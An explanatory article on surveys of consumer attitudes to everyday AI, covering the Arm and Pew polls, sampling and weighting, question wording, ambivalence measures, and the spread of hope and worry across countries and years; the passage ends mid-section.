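# Consumer attitudes to everyday AI: jobs, security, privacy and acceptance

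## What everyday AI is and who asks consumers about it

Consumer attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) are what people think and feel about AI in everyday products and services, and what they are willing to do with it. Companies, universities and polling organisations have surveyed consumers about it since about 2017. They have repeatedly found both hope and worry, often in the same person, while use continues to grow. Jobs and personal data are among the most persistent worries.

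Everyday AI here means AI that people encounter as consumers. The most obvious example today is the chatbot, a program such as ChatGPT or Gemini that converses in writing or speech. Other examples are the summaries at the top of search results, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, recommendations from Netflix or online shops, the face recognition that unlocks a phone, and heating systems and security cameras that learn a household's routine. The term excludes military systems and factory robots, although people who are asked only about "AI" in a poll may well have these in mind.

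### Attitude, acceptance and trust

An attitude is how favourably or unfavourably a person judges something. Acceptance is willingness to use AI, or to let others use it on oneself. Trust is willingness to rely on an AI system, or on the company or government behind it, when one could be harmed. A person can easily have one of these without the others. A customer may dislike an automated helpline but use it anyway because no human picks up. Someone who enjoys a chatbot's recipes may still refuse to show it a tax return.

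In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "trust" and related terms interchangeably. "Trust" dominates, appearing more than 100 times in the average paper, though only around a tenth of the papers specifically study it. The word also covers several things. For example, a patient's trust in an AI diagnosis may depend less on the software's accuracy than on the health service that bought it.

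Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act towards it, and warn that none of the three translates directly into another. They draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of its public opinion questions concern what people think, which includes their knowledge, beliefs and evaluations. Feelings and behaviour get much less attention, which makes it harder to learn why worried people keep using a product.

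### The Arm surveys of 2017 and 2020

Much of the early consumer research came from businesses. PwC, Accenture, HubSpot and IKEA published reports on public feeling about AI in 2016 and 2017. Arm, a British chip designer, commissioned a survey from the London agency Northstar Research Partners in 2017. Northstar questioned 3,938 people online, according to The Drum's *Global consumers reaching a better understanding of artificial intelligence*. The respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Germany, China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

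Arm reported in *Robots to Enhance, Not Replace Humans in Most Jobs* that 61% of respondents thought society would become better with more automation and AI. The Drum added that about 22% expected it to make certain aspects of society worse. Respondents in Asia were the most positive about a robotic future, followed by Americans and then Europeans.

Northstar also asked for the biggest benefit and the biggest drawback of a future in which AI significantly affects life:

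| Biggest benefit | Share | Biggest drawback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances that help humans, for instance in medicine and science | 37% | Fewer or different jobs for humans | 30% |
| Robots doing tedious or dangerous tasks | 29% | Giving machines some control over our lives | 20% |
| Lower business costs, so better service and lower prices | 19% | More data shared and potentially stolen online | 18% |
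| Less chance of human accidents and mistakes | 11% | Fewer opportunities for humans, feeling less useful, too much free time | 12% |
| More free time | 5% | Machines becoming independent and thinking for themselves | 11% |
| | | People building relationships with machines more than with humans | 9% |

Each column of percentages adds up to about 100, so each respondent chose only one top concern. The 18% are therefore those who considered data the worst problem, and the number who worried about it at all was surely larger. When Northstar asked more directly three years later, three in four respondents said they were worried about theft of their data.

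Jobs led the list of drawbacks, yet the same respondents expected robots to enhance rather than replace humans in most jobs. They thought manufacturing and banking would be disrupted most, and that people would still do the cooking, firefighting and farming. In *What people think about AI will surprise you*, a post on Arm's own blog, Haas (2017) wrote that people leaned to the optimistic outcome by a wide margin. Further down, the post mentions that more than half had concerns about machines becoming more intelligent than humans. If everyone answered both questions, the 61% who were optimistic and the more than half who were concerned must overlap, so at least one respondent in ten held both views.

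Arm repeated the survey with 3,804 people in the same eight countries. *AI Today, AI Tomorrow* (Arm, 2020) found that a majority again thought AI would make the world better. Germany stood out for its concern about AI's impact on people's lives, at 41%. Optimism and excitement dominated among people under 45, while older respondents were both optimistic and concerned.

People's main worries varied by where they lived. Respondents in Germany and Sweden worried most about losing control, meaning AI decisions that override human ones. In China, Japan and Taiwan, the largest worry was data privacy and possible breaches. In the United Kingdom and the United States, it was work, and over half of British respondents chose either direct job losses or the wider social effect of fewer opportunities for humans. The national samples ranged from 200 to 1,000 people, so the smaller ones support only rough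 comparisons.

In the 2020 survey, 90% of people understood that voice assistants use AI, but almost a third thought that online shops, streaming video and social media did not, although all of them did. Asked how essential AI was to each technology, 58% said it was essential to voice assistants and only 22% said so of online shopping. Yet 67% shopped online regularly, while 37% regularly used a voice assistant. People were therefore less likely to notice the AI they used more often. Arm attributed this to conversation, because people see intelligence in a device that takes commands and replies but not in an algorithm that reorders a list of films. When people answered general questions about AI in those years, they were probably thinking of talking devices and robots.

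Both surveys have the same two weaknesses, the first of which is their sponsor. Arm sells the chip designs on which AI products run, so it had an interest in finding that the public was ready for them. It also asked where people wanted their data processed, and it benefits from processing on the device because its designs are in most phones. These interests bear on which questions Northstar asked and which answers Arm put in the headline, though they do not make the numbers false.

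The second weakness, which undermines the 61% figure more, is that Northstar screened its respondents. In 2017 it interviewed only people with some knowledge of AI. In 2020 it excluded anyone who knew less than "a bit" about AI or thought AI would never affect the way humans live. The 2017 survey may also have excluded people who expected no effect, since The Drum reported that 100% of its respondents expected AI to have a far greater impact by 2027, and such agreement is unlikely without that filter.

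The effect of a filter like this depends on how many people it excludes and how they would have answered. If a fifth of adults would have failed the screen and 40% of them expected AI to improve society, the figure for all adults would be about 57% instead of 61%, still a majority. If two-fifths would have failed it and only 30% of them expected AI to improve society, the figure would be about 49%, just under half. The Arm surveys are best read as evidence about interested consumers in eight fairly rich or fast-growing economies, before chatbots were common.

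They are out of date even for that group. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing concern in some of the 37 countries surveyed, and the title of Park (2026), *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, points to a similar shift in the United States.

### How pollsters choose whom to ask

To describe a whole population, a pollster needs a sample that does not depend on who is interested in the subject. In a probability sample, people are invited at random, and nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheap and quick, but their members have chosen to spend time answering questions on a screen, which could bias the results of a survey about technology.

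The American Trends Panel, run by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, uses the more expensive method. Pew posts invitations to a random selection of home addresses from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes part. People who join answer repeated surveys, mostly online, though some are interviewed by telephone. For its main AI survey of February 2026, Pew approached 5,854 panel members and 5,119 (87%) replied (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*).

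They also report a cumulative response rate of 3%. Both numbers are correct, because the second also counts people lost at earlier stages, starting with recruitment. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its spring survey gives the rate at each stage for a similar wave in March: 12% of the people approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 87% of the active members sampled replied. Multiplying these rates gives 3%.

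Pollsters use weighting to correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented among respondents. If young adults make up 20% of the population but 10% of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. Pew weights its American sample by age, sex, education, race, region, party, past vote and several other traits, including how often people use the internet, which matters a lot for questions about AI. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people who distrust technology companies throw the invitation away, and they resemble everyone else in age, schooling and internet use, the weighted results will still underrepresent them.

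The margin of error is how far a result may stray from the true figure by chance alone. For a simple random sample of 5,119 people and an answer near 50%, the usual formula (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 5,119)) gives about 1.4 percentage points either way, and the true figure would lie within that range in 95 samples out of 100. Gottfried and colleagues give 1.6 points because uneven weights reduce precision. Smaller groups have wider margins. In the March wave, some questions went to only half the sample, and the margin for the 769 Republicans and Republican-leaning respondents in one half was 4 points. The margin does not include the effects of question wording, which can be larger than the margin itself.

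Pollsters also check for careless answers. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, polled 2,015 American adults in October with the company Ipsos. The questions about use included a made-up AI service, and Ipsos drops anyone who ticks it.

### The surveys that recur

A few surveys supply much of the evidence on consumers and AI. Most of Pew's US figures come from its American Trends Panel. For other countries, Pew has its Global Attitudes Survey, which polling firms conduct each spring with national samples, by telephone, face to face or online depending on the country. According to The Wire's *The World Has Lost Faith in Trump, India Remains Uncertain*, the 2026 round reached about 42,000 people in 36 countries between February and May. Lippert counts 37 countries, presumably including the United States.

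The Ipsos AI Monitor covers similar ground by a different route. Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, has run it every year since 2022, and the 2025 edition questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its respondents come largely from online panels, and in poorer countries such panels lean towards people who are urban, educated and connected. The list of countries also changes between editions, so a shift in the global average may reflect a new list rather than a change of mind. (Ipsos has a probability panel in the United States as well, which is the one Epoch AI used. The name of the polling company does not settle the quality of the sample.)

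Three more surveys cover American adults only. Gallup and Bentley University ask about AI and business through Gallup's panel, which it recruits at random. Quinnipiac University is known for telephone polls in which live interviewers dial randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. It uses NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, a probability sample of households that answers online or by telephone.

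### What researchers have studied, and where

Academic research has grown quickly alongside these polls. Biały and colleagues collected 251 studies dating from 2011 to 2025, more than half of which appeared in 2023 or 2024. Nearly 60% of the studies use surveys, another 12% use survey experiments, and about 8% use interviews.

The largest group, 99 studies, deals with AI in general. It is unclear what respondents in these studies had in mind, since almost a third of Arm's respondents in 2020 thought that online shops, streaming video and social media used no AI. The most studied particular fields are security (29 studies), healthcare (26) and public administration (21). Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, has 16 studies. The review has no category for voice assistants, recommendations or smart home devices. This may be partly because every search query contained the word "public", which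 could easily have missed marketing studies that refer to "consumers" instead.

The research is also unevenly spread across countries. About 28% of the papers study the United States, just under 10% Germany, 9% the United Kingdom and 8% China. India, the most populous country, is covered by under 6%. Only about one paper in ten compares several countries. Dreksler and colleagues found the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in their own collection of surveys and cautioned against applying American and European findings elsewhere.

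Gallup, with Microsoft as partner, is using its 2026 World Poll to ask people in more than 140 countries about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes to it. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe how hard it is to write one set of questions for all of these countries, since wording that is plain and relevant in one can confuse people in another.

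## How surveys measure mixed feelings

Someone may be glad that a chatbot can draft a difficult letter but uneasy about where the letter's contents go. A pollster can ask that person to weigh the two feelings against each other and give a single answer, or can ask about each feeling separately. Most well-known figures on consumers and AI come from one of these two formats, and results from one format are not interchangeable with results from the other.

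### One answer or two

The Pew Research Center asks respondents to give a single answer on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Pew swaps the first two options between respondents, because some people pick the first answer they see, and always puts "equally" last. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew's *Attitudes about AI* (2026).

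Pew's question shows which way people lean, but "equally" groups together people with very different feelings. Someone who follows AI closely, expects it to cure diseases and fears it will take her job may choose it. So may someone who has hardly thought about AI and feels a little excitement and a little concern, or nothing at all. Pew offers no "neither" option and only about 1% of respondents leave the question blank, so indifferent people have to choose one of the three answers, and "equally" is the closest fit. The other two answers can also hide mixed feelings, because someone who is more concerned than excited may still be very excited.

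For its AI Monitor, Ipsos asks people separately whether products and services using AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. People can say yes to both, one or neither, so Ipsos can use its own data to distinguish those with mixed feelings from those with neither feeling. The headline figures show only how many people were excited and how many were nervous, not how many were both. The two pollsters also ask about different things. A person can be concerned about what AI does to schools without feeling nervous about a phone that sorts photographs.

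A checklist gives different results again. Around the start of April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". About ten days earlier, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of a random telephone sample were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Public concern surely did not fall by almost half in ten days. Quinnipiac asked everyone to rate their concern, and mild concern counted. On a checklist, people tick the words that fit best, so those who left "concerned" blank may have been unconcerned, only mildly concerned, or content to tick a similar word such as "cautious", which 54% chose.

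### A score for ambivalence

An ordinary scale from negative to positive can hide mixed feelings. Priester and Petty (1996) use the example of Hamlet, whose attitude to suicide might come out as "neutral" or "slightly positive" on such a scale, with all his conflict and indecision lost. Since the 1940s, researchers have therefore proposed measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately.

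In practice, a researcher asks people to consider only their positive thoughts and feelings about something, ignore the negative ones, and rate how positive they are. A second question reverses the instruction. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin combined the two ratings in 1995 with this formula:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of the positive feeling and N the strength of the negative one. The first part is their average, so strong feelings raise the score. The second part is the gap between them, so one-sided feelings lower it. Here are three people who have rated their hope and their worry about AI from 1 to 5:

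| Hope (P) | Worry (N) | Average | Gap | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The person in the top row is torn, the next is an enthusiast and the last is lukewarm. The torn and the lukewarm person would both answer "equally" to Pew's question, but their scores under the formula differ by three points.

The score also loses information. Someone with a hope of 5 and a worry of 3 has an average of 4 and a gap of 2, so they score 2, the same as the lukewarm person. Swapping the hope and worry ratings doesn't change the score, so it doesn't show whether someone is more hopeful or more worried.

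*Ambivalence versus Valence* addresses a related problem, which arises when most people lean the same way. If everyone's hope (P) exceeds their worry (N), the formula reduces to (3N − P)/2, and the score rises mainly because worry rises. A company that found "ambivalent" customers avoiding its product might then have found only that worried customers avoid it. The paper recommends keeping the two ratings separate in the analysis, an approach it tried with 286 American and 126 Chinese participants. Americans mostly lean negative about AI, so a high score among them would instead largely reflect some remaining hope.

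Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, tested whether the score matches what people say they feel. In the study, 100 German students read four character traits of an invented fellow student. The traits were all good for some students, all bad for others and mixed for the rest. The students then rated their positive and negative feelings separately and also said directly how mixed their feelings were. The formula gave its highest average score for students who had read two good and two bad traits, as it should. Its correlation with directly reported mixed feelings was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. This was the highest of the six formulas Riketta compared, but many people still have conflicting ratings without feeling especially torn, or feel torn without conflicting ratings. In the earlier studies Riketta reviews, the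 correlations for the various formulas were lower, between 0.21 and 0.52.

Market researchers have also tried to measure attitudes without asking about them directly. In *AI's expectation gap*, Tyson and Marsh describe a Harris Poll study of 997 Americans that used implicit association testing, which is meant to capture immediate reactions instead of considered opinions. "Concerning" and "helpful" tied at 53%, and most of the words in the upper half of the list were positive. Tyson and Marsh infer that consumers are more open to AI than they realise. That inference seems too generous, since they count "power" as a positive word, and a frightened person might also associate it with AI.

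### How many people feel both

A simpler way to separate the torn from the indifferent is to offer "neither" as an answer. Vox Media and its technology site The Verge did this in April 2023, when they asked more than 2,000 US adults how AI's potential impact on society made them feel. According to The Verge's *Hope, fear, and AI*, 29% were more anxious than excited, 21% were more excited than anxious, 32% were equally both and 18% were neither. (Vox Media (2023) called the study representative of adult Americans, though The Verge's note on methods limits this to the online population.)

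Half of these respondents did not lean either way, and more than a third of that half felt neither emotion. If Pew's "equally" group had the same make-up, indifferent people would account for about 13 of its 37 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the surveys are three years apart and "anxious" is a stronger word than "concerned".

The Verge's results are easy to misread. A trade press summary, HealthExec's *Anxiety edging out excitement over our AI-everywhere future*, dropped the words "more" and "than", so that 29% simply "feel anxious", 21% are excited and 32% are both. Adding the 32% to each of the other groups gives 61% anxious and 53% excited. If the two feelings were unrelated, about 32% of people (0.61 × 0.53) would have both, which matches the share reported. On this reading, whether someone is anxious about AI seems to reveal nothing about whether they are excited.

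The calculation fails because respondents compared their feelings instead of listing them. Someone who is more anxious than excited may still be quite excited. The 32% includes only people whose two feelings were equally strong, but anyone in the two leaning groups may also have had some of both, so the share with mixed feelings could be anything from 32% to 82%.

When a survey asks about excitement and concern in separate questions, we can still calculate the minimum and maximum share of people who feel both. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Only 20% were not concerned, so even if all of them were excited, another 15% must have been both excited and concerned. The share who felt both is therefore between 15% and 35%, the total who were excited. In general, the minimum is the sum of the two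 percentages minus 100, or zero if that is negative, and the maximum is the smaller of the two percentages.

If excitement and concern were unrelated, 28% of respondents would feel both (0.35 × 0.80). The true figure may well be lower, since worry probably dampens excitement. Quinnipiac University's published tables break down each feeling by party, age, income and several other traits, but not by the other feeling, so they don't show how many people felt both.

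Those breakdowns are still useful, because the minimum can be higher within a group. In households with incomes above $200,000, 52% were excited and 76% were concerned, so at least 28% were both. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, the minimum is 23%. Compared with those who knew hardly anything, this group was more likely to be very concerned (50% against 31%) and more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%), so mixed feelings are not just a result of knowing little about AI. But these groups are much smaller than the full sample, so each minimum could be off by several points.

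The same arithmetic works for the regional figures that Ipsos (2026) gives in its latest AI Monitor:

| Region | Excited | Nervous | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% | 16% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% | 3% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| North America | 29% | 65% | 0% | 29% |

In Asia-Pacific, at least about one person in six must have been both excited and nervous. In Europe and North America, the published percentages are too low to prove that anyone felt both, and the excited and nervous groups could in theory be entirely different people. The possible ranges for the share who felt both overlap, so the percentages don't show that North Americans are less ambivalent than people in Asia-Pacific.

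### Five American surveys side by side

To see how much the question format matters, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys from the same year for the website Our World in Data. All five use probability samples. They include Pew's and Quinnipiac's surveys, a May survey published in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and a summer survey by a University of Pennsylvania research centre, published in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The most recent is the October poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026).

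| Survey (2026) | What respondents judged | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Their feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | More good or more harm in their own daily lives | 34% | not offered | 55% |
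| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 42% | not offered | 57% |

Negative answers lead in every row, by between 15 and 43 points. The positive share varies even more: between 9% and 18% of respondents were positive when they could choose a middle answer, compared with 34% or 42% when they could not. A newspaper could accurately report either that fewer than one in ten Americans is positive about AI or that two in five are.

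The middle option seems to attract more people from the positive side than from the negative. In the surveys that offered one, the positive share of respondents who took a side was 15% (Pew), 19% (Gallup) and 32% (Annenberg), compared with 38% (Quinnipiac) and 42% (ABC) in the polls that did not. If the middle option drew evenly from both sides, these shares would be roughly equal. Many people who call AI good when they have to choose a side apparently do not hold that view very firmly. The surveys also differ in subject and month, so this comparison is suggestive at best. A proper measurement would require one pollster to offer the middle option to a random half of a single sample.

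Strongly negative answers were also more common than strongly positive ones. Roser notes that 17% of respondents in the ABC poll called AI "extremely bad" for society and only 2% called it "extremely good". Annenberg found that 21% expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country and 8% expected a very positive one.

The way a pollster records uncertainty also affects the totals. Eleven per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion to a live interviewer, while "good" and "bad" together account for 99% in ABC's online poll. Most of that 11% would probably have picked an answer on an online form with only two options.

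Roser's title makes a claim about every possible way of asking, which is too strong because at least one poll outside his set found the opposite. In a July 2026 HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters, 56% had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, 2026). Three months earlier, 54% of voters in another poll had an unfavourable view (Fox News, *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). Both polls asked voters whether their view was favourable, so the answer format does not explain the difference. It could come from how the firms found their respondents or from what they asked first. Still, five probability samples that agree with one another are stronger evidence than one poll that does not.

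### Changes of wording and the habit of agreeing

In its first survey, in November 2021, Pew defined AI as computer programs designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs". Later versions of the question refer to "artificial intelligence (AI)" instead. "Computer programs" sounds less threatening, so the new wording may have produced some of the concern that Pew has recorded since.

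The change in question wording does not seem to explain the main rise in concern, which came later. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% under the old wording and 38% under the new wording in December 2022. It then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, while the wording stayed the same. The Pew Research Center was also still defining AI for respondents at that point, as its *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) has almost the same explanation of AI in the question just before. The excited share fell from 18% to 15% when the wording changed, and the new wording may have contributed to that.

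A survey's definition of AI can also affect which kinds of AI people think of. Quinnipiac told respondents that AI lets computers do human tasks such as creating text and images and making decisions. People who have just heard about computers making decisions may well be warier than people who have just heard about computers recognising pictures.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, perhaps from politeness or to finish sooner. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence, and it affects polls that present a single statement. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports one such poll, in which 35% agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The gap between the two sides is within the poll's margin of error of 3.2 points. Quinnipiac's respondents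 had to choose between more good and more harm, and harm led by 21 points. Agreement bias may have raised the share who agreed in Verasight's poll, although the neutral option and the different wording could explain much of the difference between the two results.

A pollster can estimate the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that the risks outweigh the benefits. If 45% agreed with that, compared with the 37% who rejected the original, the 8-point difference would be a rough measure of the bias.

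Agreement bias is a particular problem for separate questions about excitement and nervousness, because someone who agrees with everything gives the same answers as someone with mixed feelings. Suppose one respondent in ten in Asia-Pacific would agree with any statement. These people would account for 10 of the 16 points in the minimum overlap, leaving 6 points that must reflect real ambivalence. If the habit is more common in some countries than in others, it would also exaggerate the differences between regions. Pew's format avoids this problem because it does not ask respondents whether they agree with a statement.

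### Careless, dishonest and automated answers

All of this assumes that respondents read the question and answer it honestly. Opt-in panels are the most vulnerable to respondents who do not, and Roser left such polls out of his comparison. In one poll he cites, a fifth of young adult respondents called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, only 3% did.

Careless answers distort estimates of rare opinions much more than common ones. Suppose a tenth of a sample clicks "yes" or "no" at random. About half of them will click "yes", so random answers make up about 5 points of the "yes" total on any question. A true figure of 3% then becomes nearly 8%, while a true figure of 50% is unchanged. An opt-in poll may therefore be roughly right that most people worry about AI but greatly overstate how many use a chatbot for companionship, for example.

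Some bad answers come from fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how a researcher named Litman found a global trade in filling out surveys for money. People exchanged advice on getting into surveys and sold each other worker accounts. Many respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who spoke little English.

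Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an autonomous AI program that fills in online surveys. He concludes in the abstract of his paper, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. He showed that such a program can work, but not how many real surveys contain responses from one.

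Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate separate risks, though they accept that AI poses challenges for survey research. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, so they released it themselves. One of them, Gordon, works for Prolific, which supplies online survey respondents, and Rothschild used to advise the company. A later study by a team that also included Gordon found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*. Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called it "rigorous" but thought that organised human fraud was the broader challenge. Prolific has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Still, the study is compatible with Westwood's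 experiment, because it looked at how often chatbots complete surveys, while Westwood looked at what a program can do.

Random recruitment offers some protection. People can't sign up to Pew's panel repeatedly, because Pew chooses the addresses, and Quinnipiac's interviewers speak to each respondent. But a genuine member of an online panel could still paste the questions into a chatbot. This could skew a survey about AI, since the people most likely to do it are those who already use AI heavily.

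### What a single percentage can show

A percentage is most informative next to another from the same question. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Both groups answered the same question in the same week, so differences in wording or news cannot easily explain the 12-point gap. Answers to one question can also be compared across years if the pollster keeps the wording and method the same.

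Individuals can change their answers even when the overall percentage holds steady. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and in June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the positive share went from 17% to 18%. Yet the correlation between each person's first and second answers was only 0.64, so a good many people must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled one another out. Some had presumably changed their minds. Others may have been torn all along and given whichever answer they leaned towards that day.

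An overall figure also blends opinions about different uses of AI. In the earlier Annenberg wave, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, more than three times as many as expected a positive impact on the country as a whole. In the same wave, 48% expected it to harm mental health. Someone who is hopeful about new medicines and worried about teenagers' moods is not necessarily in conflict about either. Asked for one verdict on "AI", that person has to decide how much each counts, and the pollster never learns how. (Conjoint experiments, in which people choose between packages of features, can measure such weights.)

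People's opinions of AI's effect on society also don't show what they think of its effect on their own lives. In the October poll, 57% said that AI was bad for society, but 50% said that it was good for them personally. Because these shares add up to 107%, at least 7% of American adults must hold both opinions, and the true share could be as high as 50%.

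## How hope and worry differ between countries and over time

Pew's question about concern and excitement has now produced six years of American results, all listed in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*:

| Year | More excited | Equally | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
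| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

### One jump in five years

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when it grew by 14 points. It rose by one point over the rest of the period. Between those two surveys, the "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. The totals don't show how individuals moved. About 5% of adults may have gone from excited to "equally" and about 15% from "equally" to concerned, or a smaller number may have gone straight from excited to concerned.

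Since 2023 the share has stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew questioned 5,023 people in June 2025 and 3,488 in June 2026. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.2 points, so the latest rise may not be real. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, concern has kept rising among young adults even though the overall share is steady, which suggests that it has levelled off or eased among older people.

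The most obvious explanation for the jump is ChatGPT, since 2023 was its first full year. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also attributes a sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 editions of its AI Monitor to ChatGPT, and reports little change since. Because a similar shift occurred in many countries at once, a purely American cause, such as a domestic political dispute, is less likely.

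But the timing fits several other causes equally well. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Pew's December survey came after the launch, and concern had barely changed. Whatever raised it happened in the following months, when OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4, well-known researchers signed public warnings about AI, and Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over its use. People could have become worried by trying a chatbot, reading about one, or hearing their employer's plans for one. Even in 2024 only a third of American adults had used a chatbot, so many of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard. To separate these causes, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after concern rose, and record which of them had tried a chatbot in between.

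Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. By contrast, Pew's figures on unease about the growing use of AI have been nearly flat since 2023, dipping by only a point or two in 2025. Many Americans apparently took a less negative view of AI's effects for a while without becoming much less uneasy about its growing use.

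### New reasons to worry in 2026

Pew surveyed 5,273 American adults from 12 to 18 October 2026 about AI's likely effects over the next 20 years. Park reports a sharp rise in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and K-12 education (kindergarten to about age 18). Young adults drove both increases. More Americans also worried that AI is moving too fast.

These sharp rises are compatible with a main series that has hardly moved. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2024 can gain two more reasons for concern without changing their answer, because Pew's main question has no option for "much more concerned than before". With half the population already in the most negative category, the question has become rather poor at detecting additional worry.

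General expectations had been low for some time before that. In 2024, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts, according to The Next Web (2026). In February 2026, 16% expected a positive impact on society and 40% a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). Because few people were optimistic about AI's overall effect to begin with, opinion could change mainly in how many people expected harm and which harms they expected.

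Worry about AI's environmental impact grew during a public backlash against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Across the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, 49% think AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental harm and 39% disagree. Disagreement is more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, reaching 49% in Great Britain.

### Where concern leads

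Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025 and also used Pew's American panel. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned. A median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked, so Greece counts as much as India. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited. The Economics Observatory points out that concern outweighed excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea.

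Pew expanded the survey to 37 countries in 2026. By then Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The median for "equally" was 41%. The median for concern was 37%, up from 34%, but the dozen additional countries could have moved the median by themselves, so the increase does not establish a worldwide trend. Lippert claims only that concern grew "in some places".

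Gallup's results look like the opposite of Pew's. Gallup also polled 37 countries, and in 34 of them more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). One likely reason for the difference is that Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, and a person who likes AI as it is now may still be uneasy about more of it.

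Some of Gallup's other results cover only people who are aware of AI. In 25 of the 37 countries, a majority of this group expects AI to improve their daily lives. In Pew's median country in 2025, 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI. If 55% of aware adults in such a country expected an improvement, they would make up only 47% of all adults. Most of the people left out presumably have no opinion yet, rather than a pessimistic one.

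Ipsos finds excitement and nervousness almost level, at 51% and 50% on average. It adds that the same people increasingly feel both. The two averages alone would guarantee an overlap of only 1%, so that statement has to rest on the individual answers. Great Britain is far from the average on nearly everything, as Ipsos' *The British reserve* shows:

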